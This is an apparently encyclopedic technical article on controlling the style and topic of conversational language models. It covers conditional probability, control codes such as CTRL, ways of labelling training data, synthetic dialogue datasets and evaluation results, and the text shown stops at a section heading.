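# Controlling the style and topic of large conversational models: control codes, reinforcement learning and steering without labelled dialogues

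## What it means to control a conversational model's style or topic

A conversational model is a language model that writes replies in a dialogue, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Controlling its style or topic means giving its replies a chosen property, such as a cheerful tone or a focus on sport, while ensuring they still make sense as answers. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, gives the example of a customer-service agent that should sound positive in every reply. The problem became prominent around 2019 and 2020, once fluency was less of a concern. *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models* (Madotto, Ishii and colleagues, 2020) targeted style and topic because large models could already write replies that people rated as human-like.

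### How a model writes a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In a conversation, the sequence is the dialogue history, which consists of the earlier turns joined end to end. The software draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until it draws a token that marks the end of the reply.

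Suppose the history is the single message "I finally finished painting the kitchen." The first word drawn might be "How", "Nice" or "Ugh". Each is a reasonable way to begin and largely sets the tone of the rest of the reply, though the procedure has no step for choosing a tone.

Write x for the dialogue history and y for the reply, made up of tokens y₁ to yₙ. The probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it:

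p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) used this formula for DialoGPT, a conversational model they built at Microsoft. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the tokens people actually wrote next. It favours politeness, consistency and cheerfulness only where they help to predict the next token.

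### Many voices and no dial

What the model learns to predict therefore depends on who wrote the training text. DialoGPT's training text came from a large part of Reddit. Reddit comment threads branch like a tree, and Zhang and colleagues treated each path from an opening post to a final comment as one dialogue. Filtering left 147 million dialogues from 2005 to 2017, about 1.8 billion words in total.

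A message on Reddit can draw a joke, a sneer, a follow-up question or a long anecdote, and all of them count as correct replies in training. This makes a model's replies bland and inconsistent. Li, Galley and colleagues (2016), in *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model*, described the likeliest reply as a kind of consensus of everyone in the training data. In their example of inconsistency, a model trained on 25 million snippets of Twitter conversation gave Los Angeles as its home, then Madrid and then England when the question was reworded. Each answer is a good prediction of what some Twitter user would have written. Smith, Gonzalez-Rico and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling Style in Generated Dialogue*, called a model trained on such a mix of people a chameleon.

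One can put the same idea in symbols. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat the distribution of replies as a mixture over hidden "concepts" c, which may be personalities:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c) × p(c | x), summed over all c

A conversational model's replies can be pictured as a weighted sum over voices, p(y | x) = Σ_c p(c | x) p(y | c), though the original formulation uses an integral. Each voice c has its own distribution of replies, p(y | c), and the conversation history x determines how much weight each voice gets, p(c | x). A rude opening message shifts weight towards voices that answer rude messages.

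Newer models train on a wider range of text. *Dolma 3 Mix*, a current open training corpus, holds about 6.4 trillion tokens by the count in *SwaFlow* (2026), and 76% of the corpus by weight comes from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Reddit is still a source. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a later training stage for the open model of that name in which question-and-answer text made from Reddit supplies about 6% of the tokens.

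Chat assistants have a recognisable default voice, which they get from post-training, a further round of training on dialogues between a user and an assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that the first round of training teaches a model to simulate many characters, including forum writers with their styles, and that post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant. In line with this, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) and *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) report that post-trained models produce more uniform output than the models they started from.

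A conversational model has default tendencies in style and topic, but its network takes in only tokens and has no separate input for cheerfulness or sport. Changing the style or topic therefore requires putting the request into the tokens or changing something else in the system.

### Attribute, style, topic and persona

An attribute is any property that a reply should have. Topic is what the reply is about, and style is how it is written, such as its tone, formality, sentiment or length. Madotto and colleagues give an example in which two people discuss trying bull riding and the model continues the conversation under each of six attributes. Three of these concern style (positive, negative, question) and three concern topic (business, science and technology, sport). The positive reply opens with "That would be wonderful!", the business reply is about finishing a shift at work, and the sport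 reply proposes going on Wednesday at seven with a friend who rides bulls.

Researchers define "style" differently. Liang and colleagues treat sentiment as a separate attribute, and they put length, vocabulary and format under "content control", which covers requirements that a text either meets or fails. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (Cho, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) collected 13 common style words from prompts that researchers had written for their agents, including friendly, professional, curious, outgoing, impartial and expert. "Expert" surely concerns what the reply contains as much as how it sounds.

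Persona is harder to separate from style, because style is part of it. Li and colleagues define a persona as the character an artificial agent plays in conversation, made up of background facts, language behaviour and interaction style. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) uses the word more narrowly, to mean an invented background plus stories of past experience. The dataset paper *Image Chat* (2018) calls its 215 labels, such as "sympathetic" and "scholarly", style traits, while *Open-Domain Conversational Agents* (2020) calls the same labels personality traits.

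Smith and colleagues gave their models the label "Rustic (Rural)" from that set as a style, but some of the resulting replies made biographical claims. In a conversation about studying English, the reply included "I grew up in the south", and in another about the weekend, it included "I live in the country". The second claim led the human partner to ask where in the country, and the model, by then under the label "Serious", had to come up with a place (Georgia).

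That suggests a rough test. An attribute is style if a speaker can change it from one reply to the next without contradiction, like cheerfulness, and persona if it has to stay the same, like having grown up in the south. The test can classify phrases in a reply but not labels like "rustic", which evoke both style and persona. Smith and colleagues concluded that what their models had learned as style was a mixture of persona traits, moods, tones and word choice.

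### Control as a conditional probability

Let a stand for the chosen attribute. The unaided model offers p(y | x), the probability of a reply given the history. Control asks for p(y | x, a), the probability of a reply given the history and given that the reply has the attribute. Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(y | x, a) ∝ p(y | x) × p(a | x, y)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the probability of each possible reply is the product of the two factors, rescaled so that the probabilities of all replies add up to one. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) give the same rule for text without a dialogue history, and point out that an ordinary generative model learns only the first factor.

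The first factor comes from the base model, meaning the model without any control method, and keeps the reply fluent and relevant. The second factor is the probability that the reply has the attribute in this conversation, which an attribute classifier, a model that scores text for an attribute, can estimate. This probability also depends on the history x, because "Great, another meeting" can be sarcastic or sincere depending on what came before. For this reason, Smith and colleagues included the previous turn in their classifier's input. Many classifiers take only the reply as input, which works reasonably well for a topic like sport but poorly for sarcasm.

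Go back to the painted kitchen, pretend that only three replies are possible, and let the attribute be "cheerful". The numbers are invented.

| Reply | Base probability | Probability of "cheerful" | Product | After control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How long did it take?" | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.2 |
| "Nice, I bet it looks good." | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| "Hooray! Best kitchen ever!" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.3 |

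Dividing each product by their sum, 0.30, gives the last column. The neutral question drops from first place to last. The most cheerful reply triples its share but still ranks below the middle one, which is a much more natural reply.

Many methods add a strength setting, which acts like an exponent on the second factor. An exponent of zero leaves the base model unchanged. An exponent of two gives the three replies probabilities of about 0.04, 0.46 and 0.50, making "Hooray!" the most likely. At higher exponents the base model has little influence. That does little harm when the only options are three sensible replies, but a real model can produce any string of tokens, including strings that a classifier scores highly but that mean nothing to a reader. Dathathri and colleagues warn of this outcome when only the attribute guides the text.

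The sum, 0.30, is the probability that the base model's reply would be cheerful without any control. A simple way to sample replies with exactly the probabilities in the last column is to draw a reply from the base model, keep it with probability equal to its attribute score, and draw again if it is rejected. This takes a little over three draws on average here, but a thousand for an attribute that appears once in a thousand replies.

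Listing every reply, as the table does, is impractical for a real model. DialoGPT has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows roughly 10⁹⁴ different replies of twenty tokens. The software must also choose the first token before there is a reply to classify. Practical methods approximate the formula or train a model to produce p(y | x, a) directly.

### Where control can enter, and when somebody pays for it

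There are five places to intervene, and each has its own bill.

| Place | What changes | Labelling | Training | Each reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | A tag naming the attribute goes into the input | A label for every tagged example | All or most of the model | Almost nothing |
| Weights | Further training moves the model towards the attribute | Chosen examples, or human judgements of replies | The model, or a small module added to it | Nothing, or very little |
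| Activations | The numbers inside the network shift while it runs | A modest set of labelled or contrasting texts | A small classifier, or none | From one addition to several extra passes per token |
| Word scores | Candidate tokens gain or lose probability | A word list or labelled texts | A small classifier, or none | Extra scoring at every token |
| Prompt | Instructions or examples join the history | None, or a few examples | None | Extra tokens to read |

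The first two rows are similar because new training data also changes the weights, but they produce different models. A model trained with tags takes the attribute a as an input and can switch attributes from one reply to the next. A model fine-tuned on cheerful text, meaning trained further on a smaller, chosen set of cheerful data, still computes p(y | x), but is now cheerful by default.

In Bigelow and colleagues' account, prompts and changes to activations are similar because both affect how strongly a model favours one voice in the mixture. A prompt supplies evidence for that voice, while a change to the activations alters the weight the voice had before any evidence.

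The most efficient way to control a model depends on the job. A company with one fixed tone and millions of users can justify extensive training, because it trains once and every reply afterwards takes little extra computation. Someone who wants to try ten attributes in an afternoon would rather train less and use more computation for each reply. In 2019, Dathathri and colleagues compared 1.6 billion trainable parameters for a model built around tags with about a thousand per attribute for a small classifier attached to an existing model. Labelling is a difficulty because dialogues labelled for a new attribute rarely exist.

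### The usual measures

The two factors in the formula correspond to checking whether the reply has the attribute and whether it is still a good reply. Five measures recur, and how reliable they are is a separate question.

- **Classifier accuracy** is the share of replies that an attribute classifier assigns to the intended attribute, preferably a classifier that played no part in the steering.
- **Perplexity** measures how surprising a text is to a language model, usually a different one from the model that wrote it; a perplexity of 40 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens, and lower usually means more fluent.
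- **Distinct n-grams** are the number of different runs of one, two or three words in a set of replies, divided by the length of the text, which exposes a model that has found one safe cheerful sentence and repeats it.
- **A human A/B comparison** shows people two replies in random order, without saying which method wrote which, and asks which one has more of the attribute or reads better.
- **An LLM judge** is a language model that scores replies or makes the same kind of comparison in place of people, often reported as a win rate, where 50% against a neutral reply means that the judge found no difference overall.

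## Where the labels come from when no labelled dialogues exist

The most direct way to teach a model a cheerful tone is to train it on cheerful replies paired with the messages they answer. An ideal training example contains a dialogue history, a reply that fits it and a label naming the reply's attribute. In the painted kitchen example, these could be the opening message, the reply "Nice, I bet it looks good" and the label "cheerful". A second reply to the same message with a different label helps further, because the tone changes while the subject stays the same.

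Few dialogue datasets have labels for tone, because researchers mostly collected them for other purposes. Smith and colleagues used four public datasets, none of which has such labels. ConvAI2 has about 140,000 conversations between people playing invented characters, and Wizard of Wikipedia has 22,000 about encyclopaedia articles. EmpatheticDialogues has 25,000 in which one person describes an emotional situation and the other sympathises, and BlendedSkillTalk has 5,000 that mix all three activities. EmpatheticDialogues comes closest to having tone labels, with 32 sentiments such as "surprised" and "proud", but these describe the situation, and a speaker can describe a sad situation in a dry tone.

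Each new attribute needs newly labelled data, since labels for cheerfulness don't help with formality. Combining attributes requires even more. Ten styles and twenty topics make 200 combinations, or 100,000 replies at 500 examples each, and three levels of formality would triple that. Sun, Xu and colleagues faced this problem in *Stylized Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation via Disentangled Template Rewriting*. They wanted polite or upbeat replies that also conveyed facts from a document, but had no data that combined a conversation, a document and a reply in the right style.

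### Rules

A program can label some attributes without human help. The simplest rule counts a reply as a question if it contains a question mark. *What makes a good conversation?* (See et al., 2019) controlled question-asking, repetition, specificity and relatedness to the previous message. A program can compute at least a rough version of each from the words alone. A rule can run over every reply in an existing dialogue set, so each labelled reply already has its conversation history.

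The question-mark rule is wrong about "Could you be any slower?", which has a question mark but doesn't call for an answer, and about "Tell me which colour you chose", which calls for an answer but has no question mark. These errors are tolerable. For tone, however, a rule has to rely on typical words and punctuation, and a model can satisfy it without getting the tone right. In *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue*, Zhu (2026) extracted characteristic keywords for fictional characters and asked several models to rewrite neutral sentences in each character's voice. One sentence said that the speaker had no plans for the weekend and would keep training. GLM-4.7, a large prompted model, turned it into a speech about alchemy and a contract, with phrases taken directly from the keyword list. Its rewrites scored 0.958 out of 1 for similarity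 to the characters' style but only 0.614 for keeping the meaning.

### Image-Chat, and labels carried over by a classifier

Image-Chat, the set of conversations about photographs behind the 215 style labels, is the closest large dataset to the ideal. To collect it, researchers showed two crowdworkers a photo, gave each a random style, such as "fearful" or "skeptical", and asked them to chat in that style for three turns. *Image Chat* reports 202,000 dialogues with 401,000 utterances. The researchers banned careless workers and had other people check a subset, in which 83.1% of the utterances clearly fitted the assigned style. Some of the rest were not the workers' fault, since not every sentence can express a style.

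Assigning styles at random gives every style similar coverage, but people don't choose their tone that way. The photos are a bigger problem, because a remark like "the dog next to the statue seems bored" makes no sense to a reader who cannot see the dog. Smith and colleagues first trained a model on Image-Chat with its labels, together with the four text-only sets without labels. The model's replies sometimes referred to a photo when there was none. According to a classifier, the replies also matched the requested style 16.7% of the time in Image-Chat conversations but only 5.7% of the time in BlendedSkillTalk conversations.

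They therefore kept the labels and dropped the photos:

1. They took a conversational model with 2.7 billion parameters, added a classification layer, and trained it to name the style of an Image-Chat utterance. They used only the second and third turns, because the first depends most on the photo.
2. They ran this classifier over every utterance in the four text-only sets and recorded the style it assigned.
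3. They trained a new conversational model on the tagged sets alone, without Image-Chat.

The classifier predicted the right style for 13.0% of Image-Chat test utterances, against about 0.5% by chance. It chose among 217 styles, the usual 215 plus two that appear in only a handful of examples. Exact matching is a harsh test because many styles are near-synonyms. "Articulate" and "eloquent" have the same explanation ("well-spoken, expressive"), and "kind", "caring", "warm" and "sympathetic" are separate classes. Still, most of the tags are probably not the ones a careful person would choose.

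A label that is usually wrong can still be useful if its errors are scattered. Suppose that 13 of every 100 replies tagged "cheerful" are cheerful and the other 87 are a mix of other styles. The cheerful replies are then the main difference between this group and the others, and the model learns that difference during training. Systematic errors are more harmful because the model learns them along with the style. If the classifier tags every reply that mentions a farm as "rustic", the model learns to mention farms.

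The tags show signs of reflecting both how people talk and what they talk about. The most common tags were "knowledgeable" (17.5%) and "scholarly" (10.1%) in Wizard of Wikipedia, "sympathetic" (6.9%) among the listeners in EmpatheticDialogues, and "curious" (4.2%) in ConvAI2. These match what the collectors had asked people to do. But the second most common tag in BlendedSkillTalk was "rustic" (2.9%), and it seems unlikely that so much small talk between strangers has a rural manner. The classifier may be reacting to what people mention rather than how they talk. "Knowledgeable" may have the same problem, since a sentence full of names and dates gets that tag however it sounds.

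Smith and colleagues also tested whether the tags carry information about the replies. For one of their tag-trained models, the perplexity of real BlendedSkillTalk replies was 10.15 without a tag, 9.49 with a tag that the classifier had derived from the reply itself, and 11.14 with a tag guessed only from the previous utterance. The drop to 9.49 shows that the tags carry information about the replies, but not necessarily about their style, because a topic tag would also make a reply more predictable.

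### Labelled sentences from outside dialogue

It takes less work to label only the data that the attribute classifier needs. A classifier that ignores the dialogue history needs only labelled sentences, which have been available for years in datasets of film reviews and news stories.

Madotto and colleagues got all six of their attributes this way. They froze DialoGPT, fed it labelled sentences, and trained a linear classifier on the activations of its last layer. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of the classifier's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect score is 100.

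| Data | Attributes taken from it | Training examples | F1 on test data | Best F1 known at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-5, film reviews in five grades of sentiment | Positive, negative | 318,582 | 47.0 | 55.5 |
| Daily Dialogue, everyday sentences labelled by what they do | Question | 92,650 | 80.0 | 86.1 |
| AG News, news stories in four topics | Business, science and technology, sport | 120,000 | 90.7 | 95.4 |

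Daily Dialogue is a dialogue set, but its sentences were used without the surrounding conversation to keep dialogue data out of the experiment. The sentiment score is low partly because there are five grades, and "positive" and "very positive" are easy to confuse. Even the best system scored only 55.5. Only the two extreme grades were used as attributes, and confusion matters less there.

A classifier that scores well on film reviews can still label conversation badly. A "very positive" review praises a film, but a cheerful reply need not praise anything. Technology news is full of product names, and a steered reply can use that vocabulary without discussing the subject. In the bull-riding example, the science and technology reply offers to send an email address and set up a Dropbox folder, but it isn't really about technology.

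Labelled data can be scarce even outside dialogue. Madotto and colleagues wanted to check their results with classifiers trained on different data from those used for steering. They used Amazon product reviews for sentiment, but found no other dataset with the same topic classes and had to use the test portion of AG News. The topic check therefore has the same newspaper bias as the steering.

### Unpaired text in the wanted style

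Sometimes plenty of text has the desired style, but none of it replies to a message, as with a novelist's prose or a stack of formal letters. An obvious approach is to have an ordinary model write a reply and a second model restyle it, but the second model can make mistakes because it isn't given the message being answered. In an example from *Stylized Dialogue Response Generation Using Stylized Unpaired Texts* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2020), the restyling model adds "sir" to make a reply formal, although the message most likely came from a woman.

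Their own method works backwards. It treats each stylised sentence t as a reply and invents a message that it could be answering:

1. Train an inverse dialogue model on ordinary conversations with the two sides swapped, so that it learns p(x | y), the probability of a message given its reply.
2. For each stylised sentence t, sample several messages x′ from p(x | t). Sampling gives variety, since many messages could lead to the same reply.
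3. Train the dialogue model to produce t from x′ and a style label, and continue training both models on ordinary conversations at the same time.

The message is invented but the reply is genuine, which is the right arrangement because the model learns to write the reply. Zheng and colleagues applied this to 95,100 quotations from Jinyong's kung fu novels, using 300,000 dialogues from the Chinese social network Weibo as the ordinary conversations. They did the same with 500,000 formal English sentences and 217,200 informal dialogues. Human raters judged their model's replies more coherent and more strongly styled than those of the comparison methods.

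They chose these styles because one can say almost anything formally, whereas a service agent can hardly comfort a customer in a negative tone. Even so, a novelist's text mixes style with subject matter. Characters in a kung fu novel talk about kung fu, and nothing in the data separates that from the author's way of writing.

Inventing the missing message also works poorly when the reply depends on a document. A reply about a Wikipedia article uses only a small part of the article, and Sun and colleagues found that an inverse model could not reconstruct the rest. They went back to restyling but limited what it could change. To find the words that carry style, they trained a model to fill in blanks in stylised text, assuming it would guess a style word like "good" more easily than a content word like "pizza". They then blanked out the style words in an ordinary reply and had another model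 rewrite it, trained on 27,800 positive and 27,700 negative Amazon sentences and 27,000 polite sentences. On Wizard of Wikipedia, word overlap with the human reference reply fell by 2.3 points after positive styling, compared with 11.2 points for StyleDGPT, an earlier method. The restyled replies were slightly less positive than StyleDGPT's, though, scoring 0.338 for positive sentiment against 0.354.

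### Dialogues written by a language model

A language model can also write the missing examples. Madotto and colleagues did an early version of this by training adapters on replies they had already steered. Once models could follow a written description of a style, even the classifier became optional. In *StyleChat*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write a description and sample sentences for each of 38 styles, and human annotators picked the best samples. GPT-4 then read everyday conversations from an existing dataset and wrote replies in each style, and annotators checked the replies. This produced 24,728 dialogues with all three parts of the ideal example, and adding a style takes little more than writing a new description.

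It is unclear whether people with that style would write this way. In *BIG5-CHAT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to tie the text to real people. They started with 846,304 Facebook posts whose writers had scores for the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They trained a model on the posts for each trait and used it to influence another model's word choices as that model wrote replies. Using 10,000 scenarios for the high and low levels of each trait, they generated 100,000 short dialogues. A classifier recognised the intended trait level in 80.4% of the trained models' texts, against 59.2% for prompted GPT-4o-mini. The gap is large, but the classifier had learned from the same collection of Facebook posts and the test used completed posts, not the dialogues, so the result shows that the models had learned how the traits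 appear on Facebook.

These data are still in use. Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026), in *FATE-5*, combine about 30,000 examples from BIG5-CHAT with 16,000 real Reddit comments, each paired with the comment it answers and labelled with its author's personality scores. They describe the BIG5-CHAT labels as clean but coarse, since a trait is either high or low. The Reddit labels are finer, but they apply to the commenter rather than the comment, so an extravert's comment gets a high extraversion score even if it is dry and factual.

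#### Too clear and too uniform

Examples generated to show an attribute tend to show it too plainly. *Dynamic Personality Adaptation in Large Language Models via State Machines* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to write sentences with scores for dominance and warmth from −5 to 5, and nearly all of them displayed a clear trait. Real conversations contain many messages like "Okay" and "No", which display none. The test set therefore consisted of 109 more realistic messages between doctors and patients, rated by three experts with a background in psychology. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found a related problem when a system extracted attributes of users from conversations. Human annotators rejected or doubted many more of the attributes when the conversations were real than when they were synthetic.

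*Facet-Level Persona Control by Trait-Activated Routing with Contrastive SAE for Role-Playing LLMs* (2026) checks its generated examples of 30 personality facets, such as assertiveness, in three ways. A second language model screened every example, ten psychology graduate students judged a random 50 per facet, and a classifier trained on the finished set distinguished the facets with an F1 score of 78.4. The students' judgements are evidence that the labels are right, but the classifier's score mostly shows that the facets are easy to separate, and exaggerated examples are easier to separate than realistic ones.

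Synthetic text also varies less than human text, at least across a whole dataset. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) scores human-written data 89.2 for variety of wording and synthetic data 79.6, and the vocabulary of the human text grew much faster as the text got longer. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), however, synthetic conversations used a richer vocabulary than real therapy conversations. Both results can hold if a model uses many different words within one conversation and much the same ones in the next. The synthetic patients also hedged more, and their emotions changed much less from turn to turn, which is a serious fault in data meant to teach emotional tone. Real data is not always more varied, though. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* found that a random sample of real chatbot users was not necessarily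 more diverse than recent synthetic sets.

A language model may miss these faults when it checks the dialogues. In *Decoupling Patient Personas and Clinical Workflows* (2026), DeepSeek-v2 and human experts scored 50 real and 50 synthetic doctor-patient conversations out of ten on several criteria. The model gave the real conversations 8.8 to 9.2 and the synthetic ones 8.4 to 9.1. The experts gave the real ones 9.7 to 10 and the synthetic ones 7.5 to 8.5.

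#### How well synthetic data replace human data

Synthetic dialogues can still be useful. In *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbasiantaeb, Belligoli and colleagues (2026) measured how well such dialogues replace human data in a related task, recognising what a customer wants. One model wrote whole dialogues using only definitions of the possible requests, and a second model relabelled each customer message. The researchers excluded messages from training when the two labels disagreed, which removed 7% of the turns in one dataset and 9% in the other. Classifiers trained on the rest reached 93.3% of the accuracy achieved with human-labelled data on a public dataset, and 90.7% on a company's own data.

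Varying the customers' writing style improved accuracy more than varying the topics. If every complaint in the training data is polite and every booking is curt, a classifier can learn to recognise politeness instead of the type of request. Style control has the reverse problem: if all the cheerful examples are about holidays, the label "cheerful" ends up marking the topic instead of the tone. Asking for varied styles from the start also worked better than restyling the text afterwards.

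Synthetic data may be the only option for very rare styles. Zhu trained a small model on 8,272 synthetic pairs of neutral and stylised sentences for eight fictional characters, most of whom have few lines of their own. Five people who knew this kind of dialogue gave the model's rewrites 4.4 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but 2.8 for naturalness. GLM-4.7 got 3.0 for naturalness, so neither model's rewrites were convincing.

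### What each family of methods needs

Most of these substitutes try to recreate the ideal example, but many control methods need less. Reinforcement learning can use comparisons, in which a person or a language model picks the better of two replies. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) describes 105,005 synthetic conversations that each end in two candidate replies, with a second model choosing between them. In a check on 50 comparisons per task, the model that judged the final results agreed with each of two people about as often as the two people agreed with each other. Cho, Kim and Cheong needed no outside dialogues for this step. Their model wrote five candidates at a time, and a larger model scored them to find the best and the worst.

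Steering vectors use contrasting pairs of answers to the same question, which differ in the attribute and in as little else as possible. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) generated 70 training pairs for each attribute. Prompting needs only a description of the attribute, provided the model has already learned what the words mean.

| Supervision | What one example contains | Methods that use it | Amount in one case |
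|---|---|---|---|
| Tags | A history, a reply and the name of its attribute | Training with control codes | 355,862 training utterances in *Image Chat* |
| Comparisons | A history, two replies and a choice between them | Reinforcement learning and other training on preferences | 105,005 conversations in *Human or Synthetic?* |
| Outside sentences | A sentence and its label, with no history | Classifiers that steer activations or word scores | 92,650 to 318,582 examples per classifier for Madotto and colleagues |
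| Contrasting pairs | A question, an answer with the attribute and an answer without it | Steering vectors | 70 pairs per attribute for Xu and colleagues |
| A description | An instruction such as "Reply cheerfully" | System prompts | One sentence |

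## Control codes: training a model on tagged text

A control code is a short tag in the model's input that names an attribute of the text. Each training example includes the tag for its attribute, and the model learns what kind of text goes with each tag. To get a cheerful reply, a user then adds the "cheerful" tag, which makes the input a few tokens longer.

Without a tag, a model has to infer from the conversation history which of its many styles to use, so a few sentences that sound like Reddit can make it write like Reddit too. With a tag, the model doesn't have to infer the style, as *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains.

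### CTRL

Keskar, McCann and colleagues at Salesforce (2019) built the first large model of this kind, *CTRL*, which has 1.63 billion parameters and was trained from scratch on 140 GB of text. They avoided the labelling problem by taking each text's label from its source. Books from Project Gutenberg got the code "Books" and Amazon reviews got "Reviews". Posts from Reddit forums got codes such as "Legal" (from r/legaladvice), "Horror" (r/nosleep) and "Diet" (r/keto). Other web pages got the code "Links" followed by the page's address.

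The researchers cut the text into sequences of 256 or 512 tokens and put the source code at the start of every sequence, so even a passage from the middle of a novel begins with "Books". Write c for the code and x for the text after it. (CTRL is not a dialogue model, so x is the whole text here and not a dialogue history.) The model learns p(x | c), the same product of token probabilities as for a reply, but with the code added to every condition. Training minimises the loss

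L = −Σ log p(xᵢ | c, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over all tokens of all training sequences

Because the code comes before the first word, it influences that word as well, which a classifier that needs a finished reply cannot do.

The same opening words continue very differently under two codes:

| Opening words | Code | Continuation |
|---|---|---|
| "A knife" | Horror | "handle pulled through the open hole in the front", followed by a scream and a weeping spider |
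| "A knife" | Reviews | "is a tool and this one does the job well", followed by a rating of 4.0 |
| "My neighbor is" | Relationships | "a jerk and I don't know what to do" |
| "My neighbor is" | Legal | "threatening to sue me for not letting him use my pool" |

Codes can also be combined. "Reviews" followed by a rating of 5.0 produced praise for a hair product, while a rating of 1.0 produced a complaint about a flimsy phone case. Web addresses allow finer combinations, even when the address doesn't exist. Keskar and colleagues invented CNN addresses for a story about a US president meeting a British prime minister, changing only the year. The model wrote about Bush and Blair for 2007, Obama and Cameron for 2014, and Trump and May for 2018. The "Politics" code with a French opening produced a political post in French, although the researchers found no such post in the training data.

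These are sample texts, without a measured success rate. They show that a control code naming a text's source controls style and topic together. The "Horror" code produces both a breathless style and a spider, and there is no code for writing about a spider calmly.

A model trained this way can also estimate the likely code c for a text x. By Bayes' rule, p(c | x) is proportional to p(x | c) × p(c), and CTRL provides the first factor. Keskar and colleagues treated all codes as equally likely beforehand and found that the top matches for a sentence calling carbohydrates the enemy of getting lean were forums on fitness, weight loss and the keto diet. However, the results were sensitive to small changes in the text. The top match for "Global warming is a lie" was a forum for unpopular opinions when the sentence ended with a full stop, and a forum for simple explanations when it didn't.

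### Tags in dialogue

Smith and colleagues applied the idea to conversation, as See and colleagues had done earlier with tags for simpler attributes. Smith's team took a 2.7-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit and fine-tuned it on the four dialogue datasets their classifier had tagged. They put each tag at the end of the dialogue history, after a separator, and trained the model to write the next reply.

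In one test conversation, the human wonders how coffee tastes in Libya. With the tag "Spontaneous", the model's reply expresses eagerness to try it, and with "Angry", the reply is that Libyan coffee is too bitter. In another, the human mentions seeing a red-haired mermaid in Mexico, and the "Knowledgeable" reply is that red hair is a recessive allele on chromosome 16. Some tags have little visible effect. For example, the "Frightening" reply to a remark about loving yourself is cheerful advice about being happy before a relationship.

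The researchers trained three versions, which saw the tag on 100%, 75% or 0% of the training examples. They then generated about 21,500 replies under each of two mixes of requested styles. One mix matched how often each style occurs in the training data, and the other used all styles equally. A classifier checked whether each reply had the requested style, and a separate small language model measured perplexity. With histories from BlendedSkillTalk, the results were:

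| Training examples with a tag | Tag given in use | Accuracy, training mix | Accuracy, equal mix | Perplexity, training mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Yes | 27.8% | 14.0% | 4.26 |
| 100% | No | 1.3% | 0.4% | 4.03 |
| 75% | Yes | 23.2% | 11.7% | 4.17 |
| 75% | No | 1.3% | 0.5% | 3.76 |
| 0% | No | 1.4% | 0.5% | 3.63 |

Chance accuracy is about 0.5%, so the tags clearly work. Accuracy was a little higher with Image-Chat histories, at 29.3% to 31.6% on the training mix and 17.2% to 18.4% on the equal mix.

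Accuracy is roughly twice as high on the training mix because the model learns common styles better. Across styles, a tag's share of the training data correlated with the model's success with it (0.66). About half of the training tags were positive styles, and on the training mix the 75% model reached 26.4% accuracy for these, against 19.5% for negative ones.

#### Why leave some tags out

A model trained with a tag on every example produces worse replies when given no tag, because it has never seen untagged input. The perplexity of its untagged replies was 4.03, compared with 3.63 for the model trained without tags. Leaving out a quarter of the tags closed about two-thirds of that gap, because the model was then trained on both kinds of input. The benefit was smaller on real human replies, where perplexity was 10.29 for the model trained with all the tags, 10.15 with 75% of them and 9.93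 with none.

However, control weakens, with accuracy falling from 27.8% to 23.2%. This trade-off is reasonable for an assistant that needs a special tone only some of the time, but an assistant that always has a tag gains little from it.

#### Whether people notice

An Image-Chat classifier assigned the tags that the models learned from, and the same kind of classifier then judged their replies, which weakens the accuracy figures. It recognised the intended style in 13.0% of human-written Image-Chat utterances but in 17% to 18% of the models' replies to Image-Chat histories, even with all styles equally common. The models probably learned some of the classifier's mistakes along with the styles, so a high score partly reflects those mistakes.

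Smith and colleagues therefore had people chat with the models, guess the style from five options and rate the conversation from 1 to 5. Each model got 110 to 130 evaluations.

| Training examples with a tag | Tag given in use | Style identified | Human-like | Relevant | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Yes | 41.3% | 3.86 | 4.03 | 3.87 |
| 75% | Yes | 34.9% | 3.77 | 4.23 | 4.00 |
| 75% | No | 18.2% | 4.10 | 4.20 | 4.08 |
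| 0% | No | 14.2% | 4.06 | 4.12 | 4.04 |

Random guessing would give 20%. People did notice the styles, but even with tags they guessed wrong more often than right. The test was also fairly easy, because its ten styles were among the most frequent in the training data, none was negative, and the researchers avoided near-synonyms.

For the 75% model, adding the tag lowered the human-likeness rating from 4.10 to 3.77, a statistically significant drop. The differences in relevance and engagement were not significant. Perhaps a partner who is "Businesslike" in every reply seems artificial, since people rarely keep to one manner so consistently.

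### Against restyling and classifier steering

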